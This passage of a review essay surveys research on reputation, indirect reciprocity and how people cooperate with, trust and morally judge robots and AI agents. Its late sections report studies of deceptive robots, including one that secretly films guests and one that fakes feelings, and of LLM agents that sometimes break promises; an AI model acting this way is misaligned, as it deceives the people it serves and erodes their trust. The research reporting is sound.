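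If the nurse helps Ben instead, both onlookers approve of her under simple standing, which counts helping as good whoever receives it. Under stern judging they disagree about her again, because the first onlooker thinks Ben didn't deserve help. Stern judging therefore spreads disagreement whatever the nurse does, while simple standing stops it when she helps.

Sigmund describes simulations in which each player kept a private list of who was good and missed some of what happened. Under stern judging, even slightly imperfect information eventually made the lists no better than random. He also estimates the share of people whom a player regards as good in the long run. Under stern judging, the share is one half, however rare mistakes are. Under simple standing, it is 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the probability that intended help fails, so if help fails 1% of the time, players regard about 91% of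 the others as good. When everyone uses image scoring, the share falls to zero. The calculation treats two players' opinions of a third as independent, which is nearly true when each player sees only a few events.

Onlookers can reduce the damage by sharing information. Milinski argues that gossip from several people spreads a reputation fairly reliably. Onlookers can also remember more than the latest event, so that one refusal to help doesn't outweigh years of kindness. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* takes a similar approach, using graded scores instead of rating people as simply good or bad.

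Judging people in groups is harder still. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled groups of three in which each member decides whether to pay into a shared pot. They found 128 assessment rules that kept cooperation high even when the pot multiplied contributions by only 1.1. Under all of them, people should contribute if both partners are good, but a good person should hold back if exactly one partner is bad. The other partner then loses a contribution because of someone else's record. Twelve of the 128 pairings of a rule with a strategy also have a tipping point. If too few people have good reputations at the start, those with bad ones have little chance to redeem themselves, and the whole group ends up distrusted.

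### Reputations that carry over to another game

People can use a reputation for helping to decide whom to help, but also to settle situations that have nothing to do with helping. Suppose two residents reach for the last free armchair, and each can insist or give way. If only one insists, that resident gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they get 2 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. They can use reputation to decide who gives way.

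Suppose people who never help give way to people who do. When they meet, the helper gets 3 and the refuser gets 1, so having helped is worthwhile if it lowered the helper's payoff by less than 2. The refuser has no reason to break the arrangement during the meeting, since he would get nothing if both insisted. He is using the helper's record to avoid a clash, not to reward virtue.

A similar arrangement is possible in a coordination game. Suppose two people can meet at a good place worth 3 to each or a poor one worth 1 to each. They meet helpers at the good place and refusers at the poor one. Helping is again worthwhile if the helper gives up less than 2. In simulations, though, this arrangement emerges only if many people favour it from the start, whereas the armchair arrangement emerges from a wide range of starting points. People who want the same armchair need something to tell them apart,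 but people who meet at the good place do equally well without looking at each other's records.

The benefit of the help, b, does not appear in either condition. Reputation could therefore sustain a costly custom that benefits nobody, such as exchanging elaborate presents that everyone throws away, because people who follow it get their way in other matters.

### Judging character from a choice

People also use a single choice to guess what someone is like. For *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett ran nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants, who read about someone deciding whether to kill one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Participants rated people who refused as more moral and trustworthy than people who were willing to kill. When they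 could entrust money to these people in a game, they handed over more to those who had refused and were more confident of getting it back.

Participants also trusted someone who had agonised over the sacrifice more than someone who had found it easy. If the potential victim had expressed a wish to live or a willingness to die, participants preferred whoever respected that choice, even when it meant killing. This suggests that people were looking for respect for others, not just obedience to a rule against killing.

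*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), a larger study, supports part of this. Everett, Clara Colombatto and colleagues asked nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders' choices in the pandemic. Leaders who were willing to harm some people for the greater good lost trust, but leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, regardless of nationality, gained it. Both positions are typical of utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall, but only the willingness to use someone for that end seems to cause distrust.

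People may also show that they can be trusted by punishing wrongdoers. Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016). In the first stage of their experiment, one participant could pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. In the second, another participant, who knew what the first had decided, chose how much money to entrust to them. The first participant could then return some of the money or keep it all. Punishers received more money than non-punishers and returned more of it. But when participants in the first stage could help the victim instead, fewer of them punished, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

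The proposed explanation is that punishing is less of a burden for people who already have reasons to be trustworthy. For example, someone who expects to stay in a community for a long time gains both by being honest there and by discouraging selfishness. Someone who plans to cheat and leave would find it harder to gain enough from punishing to make up for the burden.

Milinski draws a less favourable conclusion from other experiments, in which rewarding people improved a participant's reputation but punishing them, even justly, did not. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game* (2022), by Tommaso Batistoni, Pat Barclay and Nicola Raihani, reports results that fall in between. People who spent more on punishment were more trustworthy, and others entrusted them with more money. However, the preference for generous helpers was clearer than the preference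 for generous punishers, and punishers did not spend more when they were competing to be chosen. The clearer preference for helpers is understandable, since someone might punish out of spite, but it is harder to think of a nasty reason to help a victim.

### Cooperating without looking

People also care whether someone stops to calculate before helping. If Ben asks how long a favour will take before he agrees, Anna may think less of him even if he always agrees. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak explain this reaction with a model in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In each round, one player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount he could gain by letting his partner down. He can open it before deciding whether to cooperate. His partner sees whether he looked and whether he cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

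Suppose cooperating is worth 1 a round to Ben, and there is a 90% chance of another round each time. Lasting cooperation is then worth 10 to him in total. Nine times in ten, he could gain 2 by letting Anna down, and one time in ten he could gain 20. His average gain from letting her down would be 3.8, which is less than 10, so he does better by cooperating without looking at the possible gain than by giving up the relationship. But if he looked and found 20, he would take it, because 20 is more than the 10 he would get from cooperating.

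Suppose Anna gains 1 whenever Ben cooperates and loses 20 whenever he lets her down. If he always looks at the temptation first and cooperates only when it is small, which is 90% of the time, she can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1 a round. She is better off leaving as soon as she sees him look, even if he has never let her down. Because she would leave, Ben has good reason not to look.

The model fits many ordinary reactions, such as admiration for friends who help "without thinking twice". Experiments also support it. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand let participants find out the cost of helping before deciding whether to help. Participants were less likely to check when others would know whether they had checked. Those who helped without checking earned more trust and were more trustworthy.

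Anna wants Ben to ignore what he would gain by letting her down, but not to ignore everything else. If he took Carl's blanket for her without checking whether Carl was ill, he would be overlooking something he should consider. Similarly, the robot in the common room needs to find out how cold Anna is, but it shouldn't reconsider whether to respect Ben's ownership each time.

### Being good and looking good

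Reputation depends on what others believe about a person, so people can benefit from looking good without being good. In a 2018 study whose title begins *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that participants expected people who refused to sacrifice one person for several to be more trustworthy and generous towards strangers than people who accepted the sacrifice. (Deontological judgements treat certain acts as wrong whatever their results.) In games with real money, the two groups behaved about equally well. People do place more trust in those who refuse, as Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found, but the refusal may be a poor clue to how trustworthy someone is.

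Many people also behave differently when their reputation is at stake. Milinski describes an experiment in which 20 groups of six students alternated between contributing to a common fund and playing a game in which they could help each other. Each student had two pseudonyms for contributing but used only one of them in the helping game, where others could reward or penalise them for what they had contributed under that name. Students contributed much more under the name they used in both games. In a related experiment, contributions collapsed once players learned that there would be no more helping rounds.

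Gifts to charity showed the same pattern. In another of Milinski's experiments, students could give money to UNICEF between rounds of the helping game. When the group could see these donations, donors received more help in the next round. Students gave much less when their donations were private. Some still gave, so concern for reputation doesn't explain all of the generosity in these groups, but it explains much of it.

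The evidence that a picture of eyes has this effect is much weaker than the evidence from experiments in which other people really could see what someone did. Milinski reports that a photograph of eyes on a cafeteria's honesty box raised payments, and he takes this as a sign that concern for reputation is hard-wired. Stefanie Northover and colleagues later pooled the research in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017) and found no overall effect on generosity. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox found that such pictures do reduce antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft. Pictures of eyes may therefore discourage some bad behaviour without making people more generous.

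These incentives don't protect Ben's blanket if he is asleep and nobody else is in the room. Someone who cared only about reputation would leave it alone while the third resident was watching and take it once she had gone. She can't see what people do when she is away, so she has good reason to care whether they seem to be calculating when she is there.

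## Do people give robots a reputation?

The people in those experiments were judging one another. Residents can also judge a robot in the common room by its record, choose whether to help it, and act in front of it knowing that it sees them. Experiments suggest that people take a machine's record seriously but think a machine deserves less help than a person.

### Children who had watched a robot play

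Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, ran a stag hunt game using LEGO bricks with 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a primary school in Western Europe. Each player starts with three bricks and either plays them all or keeps them all. If both play, they get five bricks each. If only one plays, that player loses all three. A player who keeps the bricks still has three, whatever the other does.

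Each child first watched a small robot called Dash play one game with another child, whom the researchers had told to play her bricks. In half of the sessions, Dash said "I will play" and moved its bricks forward. In the other half, it said "I will not play" and stayed where it was, so the other child lost her bricks. The watching child then played a game with Dash herself. A researcher outside the room controlled the robot and made it cooperate every time in this second game. In 15 demonstrations, the other child kept her bricks instead of playing them, so the researchers excluded 15 participants from the analysis, leaving 116, half in each condition.

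Among the children who had seen Dash cooperate, 81% played their bricks, compared with 36% of those who had seen it refuse. The children clearly took into account what the robot had done to somebody else, but it is less clear why. A child who wants as many bricks as possible should play if she thinks the chance that Dash will play is above 60%, because 60% of five bricks is three. If she has just seen it refuse, she has a good reason to keep her bricks even if she doesn't want to punish it. In the donation game, the recipient can't return the favour, so a gift to someone with a good record looks much more like a reward. Neto and colleagues interpret their result as indirect reciprocity, but it fits simple prediction equally well. They accept that trust plays a part in a stag hunt and suggest using other games to separate trust from indirect reciprocity.

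More than a third of the children trusted a robot that had just let another child down. Neto and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty may explain this, or that some children thought gaining two bricks was worth risking three.

### Could a robot learn to cooperate with them?

The 60% threshold also applies to the robot. Suppose a robot is programmed to collect as many bricks as possible, and every child it meets has seen its previous game. Let p be the probability that a child plays after seeing the robot cooperate, and q the probability that a child plays after seeing it refuse. A robot that always keeps its bricks has three after every game, whatever the child does. A robot that always plays gets five with probability p and otherwise nothing. Cooperation therefore pays better if

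5p > 3, which simplifies to p > 0.6.

At the 81% that Neto and colleagues measured, a robot that always cooperates averages 4.05 bricks a game.

The condition doesn't contain q, but q affects a robot that has refused and then starts to cooperate. In its first cooperative game, only 36% of children trust it, so it averages 1.8 bricks, which is 1.2 fewer than it would get by refusing again. In each later game it averages 1.05 more than it would by refusing, so it has to cooperate three times in a row before it has more bricks in total than if it had kept refusing.

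This makes cooperation hard to discover by trial and error. Neto and colleagues simulated three algorithms that learn only from what each past choice earned and don't account for one game's effect on the next. If such an algorithm starts by choosing at random, half of the children it meets have just seen it cooperate and half have just seen it refuse, so on average 58.5% of them play. Cooperating then earns about 2.93 bricks, slightly less than the three it gets for refusing. The algorithm would learn to refuse, even though steady cooperation would earn it much more. It has to cooperate in over 53% of its games before cooperating appears to earn more than refusing.

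Each algorithm played 2,000 games in each of 500 simulations, against children who cooperated at the rates from the school.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | How often it cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Takes the option with the better average so far, but chooses at random once in 128 games | About 95% |
| UCB1 | Adds a bonus to each option's average, which is larger for options it has tried less | About 93% |
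| Thompson sampling | Keeps a range of estimates for each option, draws one at random from each range and takes the higher | About 60% |

Thompson sampling may have done worse partly because it started with no preference for either option. The comparison also favours the other two methods, because Neto and colleagues had tuned them to produce as much cooperation as possible in this game. Thompson sampling did as well as the others when joint cooperation was worth more, and none of the three cooperated much when joint cooperation was worth less than one extra brick.

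The results also depended on how the simulated children behaved. The ε-greedy algorithm was almost unaffected by q, but cooperated much less once p fell below 0.6. UCB1 could stop cooperating if hardly anyone trusted a robot that had refused. Withholding trust is supposed to encourage such a robot to behave better, but if nobody forgives it, the algorithm may never get the chance to learn that cooperation is beneficial.

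In the simulations, every child sees the robot's last game, no child meets it twice, and children keep responding as they did the first time. Real classmates talk to each other and remember more than the last game, so recovering from a refusal might be easier or harder for a real robot.

### What a machine's record is worth to adults

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested adults with a game closer to the donation game. In one of their two experiments, 1,985 Americans made 16 decisions about whether to keep a token or give it to someone else, for whom it would be worth twice as much. The possible recipients were other participants and bots, simple programs with a letter for a name and a picture of a robot. In eight of the decisions, participants first learned whether the recipient had given a token to a third party. The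 table shows how many then gave.

| What the recipient had done | Gave to a person | Gave to a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 43% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused a person | 16% | 12% |
| Refused a bot | 22% | 11% |

A bot that had helped was almost four times as likely to receive a token as one that had refused. This is better evidence of reward than the LEGO game, because the bot could not repay the participant. But a good record helped bots less than it helped people. Participants treated unhelpful bots and unhelpful people almost equally badly, while helpful bots were much less likely to receive a token than helpful people.

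If people think a machine is human, they can judge it as a member of their group. Igwe and Durrheim (2024), in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, put artificial agents among students who thought that every player was human. Two groups of four played 30 rounds, and in each round every player gave a token to someone in either group. The agents always gave to the other group. Their own group rated them as less fair than its human members and gave them about a third fewer tokens, after adjusting for the numbers of agents and humans.

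In a second experiment, the agents used a learning model to predict which members of the other group would return a gift. If they found none, they gave to their own group. The agents still gave about 70% of their tokens to the other group, but their own group no longer gave them less than it gave its human members. Participants also rated these agents as more human, on average, than the real humans. Moderate loyalty seems to have been enough to protect the agents' reputation, although it didn't persuade their group to copy their generosity to outsiders.

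### Fair agents and generous ones

A machine that always cooperates may still get less cooperation than a person does. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 Chinese students to play a prisoner's dilemma with each other or with agents based on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Before each choice, partners exchanged messages and could make non-binding promises to cooperate.

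Wang and colleagues used written instructions to make the agents selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the joint interest. Students who knew that their partners were machines cooperated with fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents, and also with cooperative ones, even though these almost never let their partners down.

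Students cooperated with fair agents and with each other at similar rates, but they didn't treat the agents exactly like people. They agreed to cooperate with the agents more often than with each other, but they also broke those agreements more often.

Fair agents sometimes broke their promises too, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Of the three kinds of agent, students cooperated most with those that broke promises occasionally. This is a poor reason to build a care robot that sometimes breaks its promises, because the agents also differed in other ways, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of why fair agents succeeded is correlational.

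I find the students' beliefs about each other a more plausible explanation. Students who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other students cooperated. Among those who played with cooperative agents, some expected others to cooperate in return and some expected others to exploit the agents. These estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than anything else Wang and colleagues measured. This fits Bicchieri's view that people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it. An agent that always cooperates may leave people unsure whether the norm is to cooperate with it or to take advantage of it.

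Because the students had a new partner in every round, they couldn't learn one agent's record and use it later. Anything they learned from earlier rounds had to be about "intelligent machines" in general. If residents of a care home think the same way, one badly behaved robot could damage the reputation of the next one.

### Helping a robot

In their other experiment, Harrell and Traeger studied what happens when the recipient of help may be a bot. They put 2,192 people into rings of four, usually two people and two bots. In each round, every member learned how much one neighbour had just given to someone else, and could then give that neighbour up to ten tokens. Tokens doubled in value when given away. Each bot gave its neighbour as many tokens as that neighbour had just given.

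About half of the participants knew which members were bots, and the rest believed that all four members were people. Since the bots followed the same rule in both conditions, Harrell and Traeger could measure the effect of knowing about them. People who knew gave 0.54 fewer tokens per round on average. This difference came mostly from people giving to a bot, while those giving to a person gave about as much as people who thought everyone was human.

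People in the mixed groups said they cared about their reputations as much as everyone else did. They were less likely to think that a bot deserved help, and this accounted for part of the drop in giving. Anyone who gave less to a bot could also expect to receive less, because the next giver gave about 0.38 tokens more for each extra token that the recipient had given.

Helping a bot also does less for a person's reputation. In the table above, people who had helped a person received a token 68% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had refused. A gift is worth two tokens to whoever receives it, so this 52-point difference brings in an extra 1.04 tokens on average, just over the one token that helping costs. Helping a bot instead of refusing raises the chance of receiving a token from 22% to 63%, which is worth only 0.82 tokens. If onlookers respond this way, someone who cares only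 about her own earnings has a very slight reason to help people and none to help bots.

### Who gets the robot's money?

Harrell and Traeger didn't tell participants what would happen to a bot's tokens, so participants could reasonably have thought that the tokens would go to waste and that keeping them would deprive nobody. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested how much this matters with 1,198 people. Of these, 899 repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves and the other more generous to their partner.

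When the partner was a person, participants made the generous choice about 30% of the time. They did so about 24% of the time when the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, whether that person was its programmer or an uninvolved participant. The figure was 13% when the machine kept its earnings, 9% when nobody received them, and 14% when the researchers gave no information about them.

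The same pattern appeared when the partner moved first, either settling the division or letting the participant choose. Participants returned a machine's kindness if a person would receive its earnings, but not if nobody would or if they had no information about this. In the shared kitchen, under Bicchieri's formula, Ben had no reason to clean up for a robot if he thought it could not lose anything. These results suggest that many people think this way, and that they become more considerate when they know that another person would bear the loss.

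People may also believe whatever allows them to keep the money. Von Schenk and colleagues asked participants who had been given no information about the machine's earnings where those earnings went, and 42% said that nobody received them. Among 150 people who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, only 18% said so, and many more guessed that the experimenters kept the money. Of the 160 earlier experiments that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed, 132 gave no information about the machine's earnings, so they may have measured convenient guesses about money as well as attitudes to machines.

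People can also give more to a robot when they learn that it has something to lose. Chen, Hu and Zhai (2023), in *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, asked participants to imagine receiving 100 yuan that they could share with a partner they had seen in a short video. In the first of three experiments, 18 students gave an average of 27.5 yuan to a human and 10.6 to a robot. In the second, with 74 people, some participants read that the robot would miss its maintenance and be scrapped if they gave it too little. They gave it about 34 yuan, roughly what others gave to a person. In the third, with 128 people, the same warning raised the average gift to a robot from about 2 yuan to 34.

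The warning may have worked because participants felt sorry for the robot, but it also made obvious what the experimenters hoped they would do, and the money was imaginary, so being generous cost them nothing. The exact amounts deserve little weight because two of the averages are the same to two decimal places in separate experiments, and some of the test statistics are far too small for the significance levels that Chen and colleagues report.

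People may be less honest with a machine that they think will not improve. The University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (2026) describes a series of studies in which people imagined that a cashier had accidentally charged them too little. The cashier was either a human or a robot, and either quick or slow to learn from mistakes that customers reported. People were more dishonest when a robot cashier learned slowly, but a human cashier's learning speed made no difference.

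In both cases the money belongs to the shop, so a customer who keeps it isn't really stealing from the robot. People may see little point in correcting a machine that will make the same mistake again. They have another reason to own up to a human cashier, who might get into trouble if money is missing from the till. The purchases were imagined, though, and people may behave differently when they are given real change.

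### When the robot is watching

*Når roboten har øyne, endrer vi adferd*, a Digi.no article by staff at a Norwegian research institution, claims that most people behave a little differently when they know or suspect they can be seen, even if only by a robot.

The best evidence comes from Harrell and Traeger's experiment with single tokens. In some decisions, an onlooker would learn whether the participant had given a token, then decide whether to give the participant one. The odds of giving were about four times as high in these decisions as in private ones, with no detectable difference between bot and human onlookers. An onlooker also narrowed the gap between gifts to people and gifts to bots, but the gap remained large.

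These onlookers could reward participants with money, so even a participant who didn't care about a bot's opinion could see that its next decision might affect her earnings. The result therefore applies more to a robot that can do residents favours, or report them to the staff, than to one that only has eyes. A robot that can do neither may affect generosity no more than the pictures of eyes did in earlier experiments.

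Chen and colleagues told some participants that the recipient would publicly evaluate their gift. These participants gave a robot about 34 yuan, compared with 12 from participants who were not told this. Being told about the evaluation barely changed what participants gave a human. Chen and colleagues conclude that people think about their reputation automatically with other people but need a reminder with robots. However, the evaluation was public, so participants may have cared less about the robot's verdict than about the people who would hear it.

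### Why the results differ

Some of these results look inconsistent because the games involve different choices. A child who plays her bricks hopes to gain two more, so she can trust a robot without caring about it. Someone who gives a bot a token is giving something up. It is therefore not surprising that 81% of children trusted a cooperative robot, while only 43% of adults gave a token to a helpful bot.

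The children's age may also have mattered, but this comparison can't establish that, because the adults played a different game with a different machine. Neto and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with adults. The effect of the machine's body is equally hard to isolate. Dash was in the room with the children, whereas Harrell and Traeger's bots were pictures on a screen. Wang and colleagues' fair agents achieved human levels of cooperation through text alone, so a body can't be essential for that. The fair agents' ability to hold a conversation may have helped, but it can't be sufficient, because the selfish and cooperative agents could converse too.

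People can be less generous when told that they are dealing with a machine, as Harrell and Traeger found with their rings of four. But Wang and colleagues found the same main pattern whether or not they told students what kind of partner they had. Hiding a robot's nature may therefore be unnecessary as well as dishonest, and it is hardly possible with a wheeled robot in a care home.

It is much easier to tell people who loses when they treat the robot badly. Von Schenk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that it matters who loses, because they changed who received the machine's earnings but kept the choices the same. A resident who blocks the robot's path for fun may think that only a machine is waiting. The robot could say, "I'm taking this blanket to Anna, and she's cold."

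## Do people judge robots by human moral norms?

A robot that acts as a decent person would can earn the same reputation only if people hold both to the same norms. In 2015, Malle and colleagues tested this with a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is about to hit a wall. A repairman at the switch can send it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner who cannot hear it coming. Some participants read about the repairman, and others read the same story with an advanced repair robot in his place. The man or robot then either diverted the train or let it continue.

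In the two online experiments, 316 participants judged whether the choice was permissible or wrong and how much blame it deserved. They thought more strongly that the robot should divert the train than that the man should, and they blamed the robot more than the man if it didn't. They generally considered it permissible for the man to divert the train, but they blamed him more for doing so than for leaving it alone. These judgements are compatible because people can hold an act against someone even if they think he was allowed to do it. The dead miner's family, for example, might agree that the repairman was allowed to save the other four and still find it hard to forgive him.

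A plausible explanation for the difference is that people can imagine freezing at the switch themselves. They forgive the repairman for a reluctance to kill that they would also feel, but they don't expect a repair robot to feel it.

Malle, Scheutz and others followed this up in 2016 with three studies of how a robot's appearance affects these judgements. Participants again blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, while the reverse was true for a human. But this difference appeared only when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. Participants judged a robot pictured as humanoid much as they judged a person. However, there is some evidence that people think less of a moral choice when an eerily human-looking robot makes it than when a person or an obviously mechanical robot does.

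In 2021, Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared participants in the United States and Japan and found that people in both countries blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. The finding that people blame robots more for inaction has held up in several studies, but the broader claim that they hold all robots to a different standard has not, because changing a robot's appearance can remove the difference.

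In the mining dilemma, the robot saves more people by acting than by doing nothing. Participants may have wanted it to save as many lives as possible, or they may just have disliked a robot that did nothing while people died. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, helps to separate these explanations because its rescue dilemma had no option to do nothing. In the early experiments, participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who were to blame for it, even though rescuing the two would have saved more lives.

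### Do people trust machines that would sacrifice someone?

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found that people trust someone more for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants to test whether the same is true of artificial moral advisers, AI systems that help people make ethical decisions.

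In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom each read two dilemmas. In one, someone's death was the means of saving others, as when a person hiding in a cellar must smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the whole group. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room full of patients into a room with one person in it. Participants gave their own opinion and then read advice from a human or a machine. The adviser either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong. Human and machine advisers gave the same justifications.

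In Myers and Everett's study, participants trusted machine advisers less than human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and blamed people more for following a machine's advice. They had less trust in advisers who recommended sacrificing someone when the death was a means of saving others, but more when it was a side effect. This partly reflects participants' own opinions, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% did in the others. Agreement with the advice was the strongest influence on trust, but after Myers and Everett adjusted for it, advisers who rejected the sacrifice earned more trust in both kinds of dilemma.

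The link between refusing harm and earning trust therefore seems to carry over from humans to machines, at least when they give advice. Myers and Everett found no clear evidence that the link was stronger or weaker for machines, although in their main analysis of trust the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). A machine can gain trust by rejecting the sacrifice, but it starts from a lower level of trust than a person does. Even when participants agreed with a machine's advice, they were less confident than with a human adviser that they would agree next time.

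Myers and Everett also found that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions, a kind of reasoning that tends to reduce their trust. Bicchieri distinguishes between empirical and normative expectations, and a person can predict that a robot will weigh one life against several without thinking that it ought to. A developer who asks people only what they expect robots to do could easily confuse the two. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on an AI's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. He calls it "a big if" whether we want AI to help with difficult ethical decisions at all.

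Malle and colleagues' participants seemed to think that the robot *ought* to divert the train. But the single miner's death is a side effect of diverting it, and most of Myers and Everett's participants also favoured the sacrifice in such cases, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. People might judge the repair robot differently if it had to push a miner in front of the train.

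In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated human and robot advisers who recommended either action or inaction in a moral dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 7, their trust in an adviser's morals averaged 4.4 after advice to act and 3.8 after advice to do nothing. When the advice was to act, they had more confidence in a robot's abilities (5.2) than in a human's (4.7). When it was to do nothing, they found robots less trustworthy overall than humans. People seem to dislike robots that recommend inaction, much as they blame robots that fail to act.

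Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The studies found that people object to machines making such decisions partly because they think a machine lacks a complete mind. For example, people may accept that a robot can plan and act but doubt that it can feel anything for the person it affects.

These attitudes do not reliably predict how people respond to a particular piece of advice. People have rated moral advice from language models as more thoughtful than an expert's, and they often defer to it in everyday dilemmas, apparently judging each answer separately. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which participants generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high,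 they attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding one, especially if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more. Fetching a blanket is a low-stakes task, so Anna would probably rather hear "I'll get you one" than an account of how the robot weighed her comfort against Ben's.

### Lies that only a robot can tell

A robot can also break a norm by saying something that would be harmless if a person said it. Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 participants one of three stories about a deceptive robot. In the first, a household robot tells Maria that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a robot housekeeper in a rented holiday house appears only to clean but secretly records video. In the third, a robot works in a home goods store and makes conversation to bond with its colleagues. While helping Anita carry a couch, it says that it will be really sore tomorrow,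 although it cannot feel anything. Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and finds another worker to help.

Participants found the secret recording the most deceptive and disapproved of it most. They thought the lie to Maria and the complaint about soreness were about equally deceptive, but they generally approved only of the lie to Maria.

Deceptiveness alone therefore doesn't determine whether people approve. Rosero and colleagues call a norm "superseding" if it justifies breaking another. Sparing Maria fresh grief is a strong candidate, and getting on well with coworkers is a weaker one, particularly when a coworker has to do the robot's share of the lifting.

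Researchers disagree about whether a robot deceives people when it expresses feelings it doesn't have. Critics argue that such expressions leave people open to manipulation. Defenders reply that these expressions are acceptable if the robot shows them consistently in suitable situations and its design gives people an accurate idea of what it can do. The participants' disapproval gives the critics some support, but defenders could also object to the shop robot, because it gave Anita a false idea of its condition.

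Rosero and colleagues didn't test human versions of the stories, so their results can't show how much more strictly people judge robots. But a man who said he would be sore after carrying a couch would probably be telling the truth, while a robot that learned its small talk by copying him would be saying something false, even if it used the same words at the right moment.

Participants who read about the secret recording often said that someone besides the robot had been deceptive, and they seem to have attributed the deception more to the designers than to the robot. This is sensible, because the robot did not choose to have a camera. The robot's maker may therefore suffer most of the damage to reputation. The comparison between kinds of deception is less reliable, because each kind had only one story and secretly filming a guest is a serious invasion of privacy whether a robot does it or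 the owner hides a camera in a bookcase.

### Whom would a child save?

People may also apply different norms when a robot is the one at risk. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* with children aged about 5 and 6 in Changsha, China. In the first study, 36 children learned that some people and robots followed conventions, such as waiting in line, while others pushed in or left a mess. The children then saw pictures of a vehicle about to hit some of these characters and decided whether to divert it towards others. After each decision, they rated how appropriate it was on a scale of seven faces.

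The children almost always diverted the vehicle to save characters who had followed the rules. They rated human and robot characters similarly, which suggests they held pushing in equally against both.

The second study replaced conventions with moral norms. Another 38 children learned that some characters protected others, while some drove dangerously, hit people or threw things at them. The children found it as appropriate to save a well-behaved robot as a well-behaved human. But they found it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, with average ratings of about 2.1 and 1.8 on the seven-point scale. Perhaps they thought that a person deserves some protection regardless of behavior, while a robot deserves it only if it behaves well. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children's beliefs about who can suffer explain the difference, but they didn't ask the children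 whether robots feel pain.

This evidence is suggestive at best. When Zeng and colleagues compared the two studies directly, the difference between conventional and moral cases was not statistically significant. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because children were supposed to rate their own decisions but gave ratings close to the minimum in cases where almost none of them had diverted the vehicle. Some may have been rating the option they had rejected.

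If the pattern is real, a robot that pushes in front of someone at the lift breaks the same convention as a visitor who does so. But people needn't give the robot the same protection from harm, because how a robot should behave and how people should treat it are separate questions.

### What a carer, an assistant and a tutor owe

The norms people apply to other humans depend on the relationship involved. A parent who doesn't feed a hungry child does something much worse than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a customer who can't pay. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* and propose that the norms for an AI system, whether a chatbot or a robot, also depend on its relationship with the person using it.

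Their model describes four functions that a relationship can serve. Care means helping someone in need without expecting repayment. Transaction is an exchange in which each side keeps track of what it gives and receives. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating concerns sexual partners. People expect different combinations of these functions from different relationships. For example, they expect friends to care for each other without keeping track of favours, but they expect both hierarchy and transaction between a boss and an employee. These expectations, as measured in the United States, predicted people's moral judgements of behaviour in human relationships better than kinship or social closeness did.

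Earp and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This looks like a serious fault if the chatbot is part of a mental health service, but it may be a reasonable way for a maths tutor or financial adviser to keep the conversation to its purpose, even if the user finds it frustrating.

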